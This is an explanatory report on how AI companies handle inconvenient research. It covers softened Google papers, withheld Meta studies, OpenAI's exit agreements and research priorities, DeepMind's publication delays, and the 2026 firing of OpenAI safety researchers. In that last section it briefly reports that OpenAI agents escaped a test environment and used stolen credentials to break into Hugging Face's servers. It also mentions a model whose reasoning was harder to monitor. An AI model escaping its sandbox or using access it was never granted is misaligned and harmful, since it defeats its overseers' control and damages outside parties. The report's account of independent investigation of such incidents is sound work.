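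The evidence that representatives kept quiet is stronger. Business Jet Traveler reports that the House investigators documented several cases in which representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In some instances, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and the design did not change enough. The investigation had a political side, since the committee's majority staff wrote the report, according to the press release *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), but the 39% figure comes from Boeing's own survey.

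### Four ways to manage awkward evidence

Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, draw on the history of tobacco, drugs and chemicals to distinguish four kinds of practice. Other sources supply an example of each:

- Information generation means influencing what research people do and how they do it. Cigarette makers are notorious for funding cigarette-friendly science, as *INDRA* (2026) recalls in presenting a search tool for industry archives.
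- Information visibility means controlling who sees a finding, inside the company or outside it. The same tool's creators used it to put together a timeline of chemical manufacturers' efforts to suppress evidence that the weedkiller paraquat causes Parkinson's disease.
- Perceived credibility means shaping how far people trust the evidence. In December 1953 American cigarette executives met to discuss the threat of government action and decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* recounts that "more research is needed" became their mantra.
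- Information acknowledgement means avoiding or limiting any recognition of a risk. According to *INDRA*, the tobacco industry's lawyers organised "caution in writing" seminars. A company whose employees never write down a worry can more easily deny that it knew.

A company can cast doubt on any research, including work it neither paid for nor controls. AlgorithmWatch reports that in a recent court case over addictive design, experts from Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. Sometimes that argument is right, since weak evidence is common. It becomes suspicious when the company asking for more research holds the data the research would need.

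These practices also need different remedies, because protecting whistleblowers can help expose a hidden study but cannot help when nobody ran the study. Ezell and Bucknall therefore include compulsory experiments among their seven groups of policy options.

### Counting AI papers

The best-known comparison of company and university research on AI is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. To find the safety research, the team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing", then had an OpenAI model check the matches. A model sorted the remaining 1,178 papers into eight categories. Institutions that wrote a paper together shared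 the credit for it.

The team found that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems in AI products that people already use, such as misinformation, medical and financial uses, persuasion and factual errors, compared with 6% of university papers. These percentages come from a separate keyword search through all the generative AI papers, so they include papers that merely mention a topic. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones counted as safety research. The search would also miss a study of lonely users that never used a word like "addictive" or "persuasive". The team did not count the safety tests in system cards.

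The breakdown by topic is more informative than the total. The rates here are the paper's counts divided by its totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
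| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Companies and universities wrote about persuasion and addiction at nearly the same rate. If companies were avoiding embarrassing subjects, the gap should be widest there, because bad news on those subjects could most hurt a chatbot's sales. Companies also wrote about errors twice as often as universities did, and devoted a larger share of their papers to safety overall, 16% against 12%. They wrote less about medicine, misinformation and finance, though universities may do more medical work simply because many of them have medical schools.

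A remaining concern is that companies aren't well ahead of universities in studying how products affect people, even though they have usage records that universities mostly lack. Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction or on users forming relationships with chatbots. The neglect may also extend across the whole field. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* cites a 2022 study in which only 2% of 100 prominent AI papers mentioned any negative potential of the technology.

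Company and university researchers have different interests, which makes it hard to tell how much their employers affect their work. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023), a draft paper, avoids this problem by studying 3,965 AI researchers who worked for a university and a company at the same time, and comparing the papers each person wrote with the two teams. Company involvement raised citations by 12% to 44%, depending on the method, probably because companies offer more data and computing power. It also moved researchers towards subjects useful to the firm, such as language processing, and away from medicine, biochemistry and physics. An employer therefore seems to influence what a researcher studies, but Yue did not test whether it also influences the findings.

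University papers are also a poor baseline if their authors have company ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in top journals. It found that 49% had recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journals' disclosure rules would cover, and fewer than half of those papers disclosed them. Papers with ties were common in research on users who share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. The study cannot prove that industry money caused this difference. But if AI research has similar hidden ties, comparing companies with universities will understate companies' influence.

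Very few studies test whether companies' results are slanted, partly because there is little to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered results for almost 50,000 combinations of a model and a benchmark, a standard test of what models can do. For 98.2% of them, only one party had reported a score. Where several had, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 7.2% of cases. In a narrower set of 181 groups of results from different organisations, 52% exceeded that threshold. These disagreements don't show whose score was right, and developers' own reports contained almost none of the details an outsider would need to repeat the tests. Independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks than for general ones.

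*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for slanted scores more directly. If companies train their models for certain benchmarks or report only their best scores, the models should look more capable on benchmarks that companies advertise than on those they never mention. The difference was not much larger than a random split of the benchmarks would produce. This is good evidence against gross exaggeration of ability, but it is less useful for judging tests of dangerous abilities, where a company may prefer a low score.

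### Are AI companies like tobacco companies?

The AI industry resembles the tobacco industry in one important way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares the two and points out that frontier developers have the most complete information about their models' capabilities and risks. The public got the equivalent information about tobacco only through lawsuits, after devastating damage to health.

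Control over the research question matters in AI research too. The drug trials, Yue's researchers and the social media papers all suggest that a company's interest has much of its effect before anyone collects data. So in AI safety research, missing studies are probably a bigger concern than false numbers.

Like AI safety staff, Boeing's representatives faced deadlines and divided loyalties, but they also had a formal duty to a regulator. An in-house researcher who tests a model under a company's voluntary policy has no such duty, which might make the pressure harder to resist. But top AI researchers are scarce and can find another job quickly.

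The size of the effect in medicine is not a reliable estimate of its size in AI. A drug trial usually measures a fixed outcome, such as how many patients recovered. An AI risk report may end in a label such as "low" without a strict definition, which leaves more room for wishful thinking, so the bias could be bigger than in medicine. But AI companies have less to lose from honesty than cigarette makers did, because they can often fix a flaw and release a better model, while cigarette makers could not remove the cancer risk and keep selling the same product.

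The biggest difference from the tobacco industry is that some AI companies volunteer alarming findings about their own products. Anthropic says in its risk reports that its models may give significant help to people seeking biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to imagine a cigarette maker in 1960 regularly publishing reports on how its brands might cause lung cancer.

Critics reply that alarm can be good for business. AlgorithmWatch argues that talk of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, has become the AI industry's most successful strategy. A model that could help build a weapon must be very capable, which may impress investors and governments. A company's interest can therefore push findings towards alarm as well as reassurance, though its warnings can still be true and sincere.

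If the critics are right, companies will be more open about dangers that make their models look powerful than about harms that make them look shoddy or exploitative. There is some evidence for this in Strauss and colleagues' complaint that companies' disclosures focus on malicious users and ignore ordinary commercial uses that may do as much harm. But the theory does not explain why Anthropic admitted that it had run contractors' chats without its biological-weapons filters for almost a year, which made the company look careless.

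A company could help settle the matter by giving outside researchers the raw transcripts behind a risk rating and asking them to rate the risk themselves before they see the official rating. One disagreement would mean little, but chance would be an unlikely explanation if the company's rating were milder in 25 of 30 cases. A stronger test would randomly vary who pays the raters, as economists did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

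## When have companies held back or reshaped their researchers' findings?

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment inside an AI company. The direct evidence comes from a handful of disputes at Google, Meta and OpenAI. Outsiders can read the actual drafts or slides in some cases, but in others they have only what unnamed people told a reporter.

### Google's language-model paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team together. Gebru wrote a paper with several colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Those risks included carbon emissions from developing the models, potential bias and misuse, according to Quartz. Google's search business depended on such models. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She objected, and within days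 she no longer worked at Google.

Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. The company complained that she had submitted the paper without authorisation and cited an internal email in which she criticised Google's progress on diversity. Jeff Dean, the senior vice-president in charge of the division, said the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing the work under way to address them.

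Dean's criticism may have been fair. A journal's referee could have made the same point, but the author could then have added a few paragraphs or tried another journal. Google, however, could forbid its staff to publish the paper anywhere. Its attempt to withhold the research failed because some of the authors worked at universities, and a conference published the paper in March 2021. The paper mostly reviewed work that was already public. If it had relied on Google's internal records, the university authors would have found it much harder to go ahead.

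### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Later in December 2020, Dave and Dastin reported in Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* that Google had added a stage to its publication review. The ordinary review checked for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. Under the new procedure, Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing any of dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry, insurance, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Internal webpages confirm the procedure, and three employees said it began in June 2020. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through it.

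Google asked researchers on at least three papers not to cast its technology in a negative light. The best-documented case concerns a paper on recommendation systems, which choose what users see next on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. In a draft that Reuters saw, the researchers raised concerns that these systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published version, they wrote that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". They also removed all references to Google products.

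Both versions can be true, since a recommendation system can spread accurate or false information depending on how its designers set it up. But replacing the danger the authors originally described with a possible benefit changed the paper much more than adding a caveat would have.

The evidence on the second paper is thinner. One unnamed source said that company reviewers had asked the authors to soften a reference to Google Translate's mistakes. The authors still mentioned having to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so a careful reader could infer that the product made errors.

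The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a *Harry Potter* novel. Researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails before it was published. The main finding stayed in, but the authors cut a passage on how such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law.

One of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, complained in an email to colleagues that Google's lawyers had made the authors replace "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks". Reuters obtained the email, which BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) also covers. Google replied that it didn't object to the subject and had corrected legal terms that the authors used inaccurately. That would justify cutting a doubtful claim about privacy law, which lawyers are well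 placed to check, but it doesn't explain replacing "concerns", which isn't a legal term.

At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean admitted that the review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff that Google needed to be comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. Google fired Mitchell the same day (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Google said she had broken its rules on confidential files. She had publicly warned that the company's review was becoming censorship.

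All three papers were softened. Dean said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, so the known cases are a small share. But the procedure also applied before research began, so it may have discouraged researchers from studying some subjects at all.

### Instagram's teenagers and Meta's headsets

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, is the clearest example of a company withholding findings. Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of internal documents before leaving that year and gave them to Congress, the US securities regulator and the Wall Street Journal. Some described what the company's researchers had learned from surveys and interviews with teenage users of Instagram, which Facebook owns. On one slide, the researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

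The company kept these results to itself, but there is no sign that anyone altered them. In August 2021, before the leak became public, two US senators had asked for its internal research on young people's mental health. Facebook did not provide the studies and said it kept such work confidential to encourage frank discussion among staff. Researchers probably do write more bluntly when they don't expect the public to read their work, and the sentence about teenage girls would have been unlikely to survive a publication review.

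After the slides leaked, Facebook argued that the press had misread them. The figure of one in three covered only girls who already had body image issues. On 11 of the 12 problems in the research, such as loneliness, girls who were struggling were more likely to say Instagram made things better than worse. Some of the research involved only about 40 teenagers. These are good reasons not to treat the slide as proof that Instagram causes harm, especially since teenagers may be wrong about what makes them unhappy. But Facebook could have published the research with the same caveats before the leak, and it did publish two of the slide decks with its own notes afterward.

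A second study came to light through a lawsuit. In 2020 the company worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happens when people stop using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings by American school districts that Reuters reported on in November 2025. The districts allege that the company then called off further work instead of publishing the results. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. The objection is plausible, because participants who know they are giving something up may expect to feel different. But a flawed method would also be a reason to run a better study, and the filings quote employees who thought the result was valid.

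Four current and former Meta employees have alleged that the company's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on young people's safety in virtual reality, the Washington Post reported. The four gave documents to Congress, and two of them, former researchers Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025.

In Germany, a mother told Meta's researchers that she did not let her sons deal with strangers through the headset. Her teenage son interrupted to say that adults had sexually propositioned his little brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his boss ordered the team to delete the recording and the written notes of what the teenager had said. Meta's later internal report mentioned that German families feared such approaches but left out the teenager's claim.

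Meta replied that privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It said the employees' examples were "stitched together" to fit a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on youth safety. Privacy law might explain why Meta deleted the recording, but it is harder to see why it would rule out reporting, without names, that a family had described such an incident. The approvals show that Meta did not ban the subject, but they don't show which questions the lawyers removed.

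If Sattizahn's account is right, managers kept this finding from the company's leaders. That is worse than refusing to publish it, because executives can't act on a danger they never hear about. Deleting evidence is also closer to falsification than anything else in these cases, although nobody has accused Meta of inventing a result.

### Miles Brundage's exit from OpenAI

In October 2024 Miles Brundage left OpenAI after more than six years. He had led its policy research and then advised its executives and board on preparing for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most things people can). He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He considered some limits reasonable for a company and had helped write several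 versions of OpenAI's own, but wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much".

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, summarised this as increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could say in published research. Brundage's own words were milder, and he did not name any paper or finding that OpenAI had blocked. He also said he was leaving because he felt he had done much of what he set out to do, and because he wanted to be less biased, which is difficult when working closely with an organisation's people.

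OpenAI wished him well and offered him money, computing credits and early access to models for his next project. He hesitated because accepting might compromise his independence or appear to. He later founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

Brundage's account is useful because he signed it and does not seem to have had a grudge. He encouraged people to work at OpenAI. But he thanked its chief executive, Sam Altman, for comments on a draft, so he may have held back some criticism. Meyer notes that Altman had previously rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Brundage's case is best seen as an example of questions going unpursued, because he described topics he could not get to rather than results he had to hide.

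### OpenAI's economists

Brundage's departure also changed who managed OpenAI's economic research. The economists had worked under Pamela Mishkin on his team. They then moved under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, OpenAI's first chief economist, who had worked in the Obama and Biden White Houses.

Tom Cunningham, one of the economists, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he wrote that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED reported the message in December, citing unnamed sources. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) recounts WIRED's findings, including that at least one other economist had left. Insiders said the company had grown more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses and preferred good news. Cunningham joined METR, a non-profit that tests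 AI models for dangerous abilities.

After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal memo that WIRED saw. Kwon wrote that he did not want staff to avoid hard subjects, but he argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world as well as studying it, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". It is less reasonable to expect this of the company's economists than of the company itself, because an economist can accurately measure how many junior programmers have lost their jobs without knowing how to find them new ones.

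OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's rigorous analysis covered both benefits and disruptions. His statement does not contradict Cunningham's complaint, because a team can publish more papers while becoming more selective about bad news.

The reporting line makes the complaint somewhat more credible. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, according to WIRED, as cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane is a political strategist nicknamed "master of disaster" while working for President Clinton. His job is to win governments and the public over to OpenAI's position, so the economists know in advance which findings would help their boss's boss. This would create pressure even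 if Lehane never intervened in a paper, but the reporting line alone doesn't prove that anyone interfered.

The journalist Jasmine Sun reported more specific claims in a New York Times essay on 30 April 2026. She had interviewed more than 50 people over two and a half months, according to her *notes on AI, labor, and China* on jasmi.news. Saunders writes in *AI Politics 13* that several sources told Sun that Lehane had killed or sidelined five OpenAI research projects, on AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the urban-rural divide, how ChatGPT steers users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Saunders notes that this was the only claim in the essay that relied on anonymous sources.

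Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." By Saunders's account, Lehane did not deny that OpenAI had given some kinds of research lower priority. Sun's sources described the policy more bluntly, saying the company refused to release anything about a problem until it had a solution. Kwon had made a similar argument in his memo, which makes their version seem more believable.

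Lehane's answer works for only part of the list. Forecasting the economy decades ahead is speculative, and Saunders accepts that a sensible researcher might not attempt it. But how many women use ChatGPT and how much electricity it consumes can be measured. Waiting for a solution before publishing also delays only bad news, since good news doesn't need one. And many of the solutions would have to come from outside OpenAI. If ChatGPT were steering students away from jobs that still needed people, universities and governments could respond, but only if they knew.

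"Killed or sidelined" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's managers may have rejected a proposal, stopped a project halfway or withheld a finished paper. Saunders thinks the reporting suggests that OpenAI made long-run forecasts and chose not to publish them, but the allegation as he recounts it does not establish that. If the economists finished the analysis, OpenAI withheld the result, but if they never did it, there was no result to withhold.

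OpenAI has published on one of the five subjects. In September 2025, the month Cunningham left, it released *How people are using ChatGPT*, a study of consumer use. Cunningham co-wrote the study, which found the gender gap shrinking. Its release shows that the subject was not off limits, at least when the findings were favorable. Nobody outside the company can know whether OpenAI would have published a study that found the gap widening.

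### OpenAI invites outside economists

In June 2026, about six weeks after Sun's essay, OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange, a programme for outside economists. It offered each project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access under a confidentiality agreement to usage data that excluded users' conversations. OpenAI (2026) gave a non-exhaustive list of ten groups of questions, several of which resemble the projects that Lehane had allegedly dropped.

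| Project allegedly dropped | Nearest match in the Exchange's call for proposals |
|---|---|
| Gender gap in ChatGPT use | Who is not benefiting from AI, and why |
| Divide between cities and countryside | Who is not benefiting from AI, and why |
| How ChatGPT steers career decisions | How exposure to AI changes students' choices about learning and careers |
| Long-run economic forecasts | None: projects last between two and twelve months |
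| Environmental impact | None |

The match on careers is only partial. An economist could find that students who use AI choose different degrees, but would struggle to study what ChatGPT had advised them without seeing the conversations. OpenAI has a strong privacy reason not to share them, though its own staff could still do the study and publish totals.

OpenAI promises that the outside economists will keep their independence in study design and analysis, but they must share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and coordinate publication through a company review. OpenAI says it will check for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are fairly specific, but "appropriate context" could cover almost any disagreement about tone, including Dean's complaint that Gebru's paper left out efforts to fix the problems. In the call for proposals, OpenAI set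 no deadline for this review and did not promise that an economist could publish over its objections, though it called the terms preliminary and left the details to signed agreements.

By August it had chosen 14 projects with 19 researchers, whom OpenAI lists by name. They include Edward Miguel of the University of California, Berkeley, who has spent years campaigning for more transparent social science. Researchers like him have reputations to protect and do not depend on OpenAI for a salary, so they could embarrass the company by complaining about a blocked paper, though they would still have to obey the confidentiality agreement. The longest projects should finish around mid-2027. If all 14 teams report favorable findings, it will be hard to tell whether the review kept unfavorable ones from being published.

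OpenAI has also started giving data to people who are not in the programme. In October 2026 it published *ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, with figures on how consumers use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries. Researchers can download these figures and match them with other economic statistics, such as unemployment. This is better than relying on the company's summaries, although OpenAI still decides what to count. *Work at the Frontier*, a study OpenAI published in November with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reported shifting demand for freelance services and larger budgets for AI-related projects.

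### DeepMind's slower publications

Google DeepMind built its reputation partly on publishing its research. In April 2025, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists, the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its publication rules. It had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members before they could publish.

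The main motive appears to have been competition. Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. That gave Google an obvious reason to be more careful about what it publishes. Delaying a paper on a cheaper way to train models also does not hide a danger from the public.

But one current employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Google's Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile tit-for-tat. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said it routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem. DeepMind said it was updating its policies in a way that preserved its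 teams' ability to publish.

The report of the new delay is well supported, because seven people described the rules and the company acknowledged changing them. The claim about the Gemini paper depends on one unnamed person. If it is true, a rule that made sense for trade secrets also gave managers a convenient way to withhold an embarrassing comparison. Even a delay can matter, because a company may well have replaced a model six months after releasing it, and a paper on the old model's flaws is then mainly of historical interest.

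### Not one clear case of falsified results

| Case | Best public evidence | What happened to the research |
|---|---|---|
| Google: language-model paper | Named people on both sides | Attempt to withhold it failed |
| Google: three reviewed papers | A draft, internal messages and unnamed sources | Softened |
| Facebook: Instagram research | Slides that the company accepts as genuine | Withheld |
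| Facebook: one-week break | Court filings, which Meta disputes | Withheld, and follow-up work abandoned |
| Meta: children in virtual reality | Testimony by named former staff, which Meta disputes | Withheld, with some questions reportedly vetoed |
| OpenAI: Brundage | His own signed account | Topics not pursued |
| OpenAI: five economic projects | Unnamed sources, and Lehane's partial reply | Withheld or abandoned |
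| DeepMind: publication rules | Unnamed staff, and a general statement by the company | Delayed, with one critical paper reportedly blocked |

None of the eight cases shows a company inventing or altering data. Falsification is the easiest kind of misconduct to expose, so its absence here is decent evidence that it is rare. Companies also have little need for it, since Google's reviewers could change the impression a paper gave by editing its language, and Facebook could avoid bad publicity by not publishing the slides.

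Withholding is the most common outcome in the table, but that may only be because withheld findings can be leaked. Haugen could copy a finished slide, but abandoned research questions leave nothing to copy, so they are probably more common than the table shows.

Company policy also matters. Saunders contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which chose to publish research on users who regretted following Claude's advice and an experiment in which junior engineers understood their work less well after using its coding tool. Saunders also observes that publishing bad results is part of Anthropic's brand. A company with such a brand gets some credit for an unwelcome finding, so publishing it does the company less harm.

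Almost all of these cases became public because someone left the company or leaked information, and the study of one-week breaks came out through a lawsuit. No company announced that its own reviewers had gone too far, and Dean's admission that Google's process was confusing reached the public through a leaked recording. The number of known cases is therefore a poor measure of how often companies interfere. A company whose staff are loyal, well paid or afraid will appear to interfere less than one whose staff talk to reporters. The known cases can also make interference look worse or more common than it is, because people who leave angry may tell a one-sided story, and researchers whose papers got through review without trouble have no reason to contact a reporter.

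Leaks can also lead a company to guard its researchers' writing more closely, which leaves less evidence for later whistleblowers to copy. The employees who went to Congress said that Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects within weeks of Haugen's disclosures. They said it suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that legal privilege might protect their messages, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal".

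## What happens to researchers who dissent or talk to outsiders?

Most of the people who exposed those cases had left their employers or were about to leave. Researchers who stay have more recent information but more to lose. A company can discourage both groups from talking by making departing staff promise not to criticise it and by firing current staff who share too much with outsiders.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

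Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. It barred them from criticising the company, even with facts that were already public, and from admitting that the agreement existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the practice in Vox.

OpenAI's leverage over departing staff came from their equity. It paid staff partly in units that gave them a claim on its profits and vested over time. Under OpenAI's exit paperwork, leavers had to sign a release within 60 days or lose even the units that had already vested. The company could also shut former employees out of its organised share sales. Because OpenAI was private, those sales were almost the only way to turn units into money, so being excluded could make the units nearly worthless even to someone who kept them.

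Daniel Kokotajlo, who researched AI governance at OpenAI until April 2024, refused to sign. He told the New York Times that his vested shares were worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. Someone with nothing particular to say about OpenAI would probably have signed without much thought, and would still have been bound if she wanted to speak up years later.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised soon after the Vox story. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and bore his signature. The signature doesn't prove that he lied, since an executive can easily sign a long legal document without taking in every clause, but his company had written the terms and used them.

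Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees who had signed one, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. In June, CNBC reported that former employees could sell shares on the same terms as current ones. These changes fixed most of the problem, although confidentiality agreements stayed in force.

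OpenAI may well be right that it never took anyone's shares, but the threat could keep former employees quiet without being carried out. It also meant that, before May 2024, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing critical was content or afraid of losing their shares.

Kokotajlo had kept his right to speak, and in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) he described a "chilling effect" among staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is one person's account, and he had left because he thought the company was unprepared for what it was building. But it fits the milder complaint Miles Brundage made when he left OpenAI two months after the article.

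### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators more access. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

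The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in which each gave their side.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR during the investigation. He wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. In the letter, the researchers wrote that nobody at OpenAI had handled such an investigation before, that the company was developing its internal policies as it went, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them as they stood.

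Mikita Balesni was working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning useful for safety checks. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote in a letter that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he coordinated the work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

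Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's programme for writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. The executive had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. She clicked on a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

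The three also denied leaking information for a September article in The Information about OpenAI's Astra model, whose reasoning was reportedly harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work on limits for such designs. They had heard rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

OpenAI gives a different account. On 1 October it said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 9 October it said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote,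 "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping the promise to outside evaluators.

The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear, as OpenAI says, or at least some were still being worked out, as the researchers say. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the policies in force that summer, but it has not. It also has not publicly said which document one of the three shared, who received it or when. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions early reports that some material may have gone to an outside safety organisation, but this claim remains vague.

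Nor have the researchers published any evidence that OpenAI fired them for caring about safety, such as a message in which a manager approved what they shared. Both sides could have innocent reasons for not publishing evidence. OpenAI may have to protect its former employees' privacy, and people lose access to their work email when a security guard takes their badge, as one took Korbak's. METR presumably knows what Korbak sent it, but it declined to comment on the firings.

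OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the three researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which favours the researchers because it suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. But the company evidently doesn't fire everybody who raises concerns, since by the researchers' own count 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that summer for slower AI development.

Both sides could also be partly right. An employee can break a rule and still be fired for another reason, if the company normally ignores that rule. If OpenAI had caught 20 other people opening a message in somebody else's inbox and fired none of them, Wang's email would not explain her dismissal. If it had fired most of them, her suspicion would look much weaker. Only OpenAI has the records of how it handled such cases. It could let an outside employment lawyer compare the three cases with similar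 ones and publish only the conclusion.

OpenAI had an earlier dispute like this in April 2024, when it fired the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He later said he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document on safety for feedback, after removing anything sensitive, and that colleagues often did the same. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised with its board did not lead to his dismissal. Even if OpenAI was right in every case, it has probably explained poorly to safety staff what they may share.

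The public argument seems to have gone quiet after 9 October, without a published investigation or a retraction from either side.

### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

A month later, the Washington Post reported that Google DeepMind staff in Britain were fighting a clause much like the one OpenAI had dropped. The clause bars them from publicly criticising Google, even after they leave. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) notes that the contract the newspaper saw gave no end date for this obligation.

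The protest followed the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left DeepMind because of its military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Liguori told the BBC she had decided to ignore the clause. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), her departure led British colleagues to check their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion. Nobody outside Google knows how many people the clause covers.

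The staff want Google to remove the clause from existing contracts. Removing it would not free anyone to reveal secrets, although some coverage calls it an NDA (non-disclosure agreement). Without the clause, a former researcher could say that Google tests its models carelessly, but her duty of confidentiality could still stop her from publishing the test results that convinced her.

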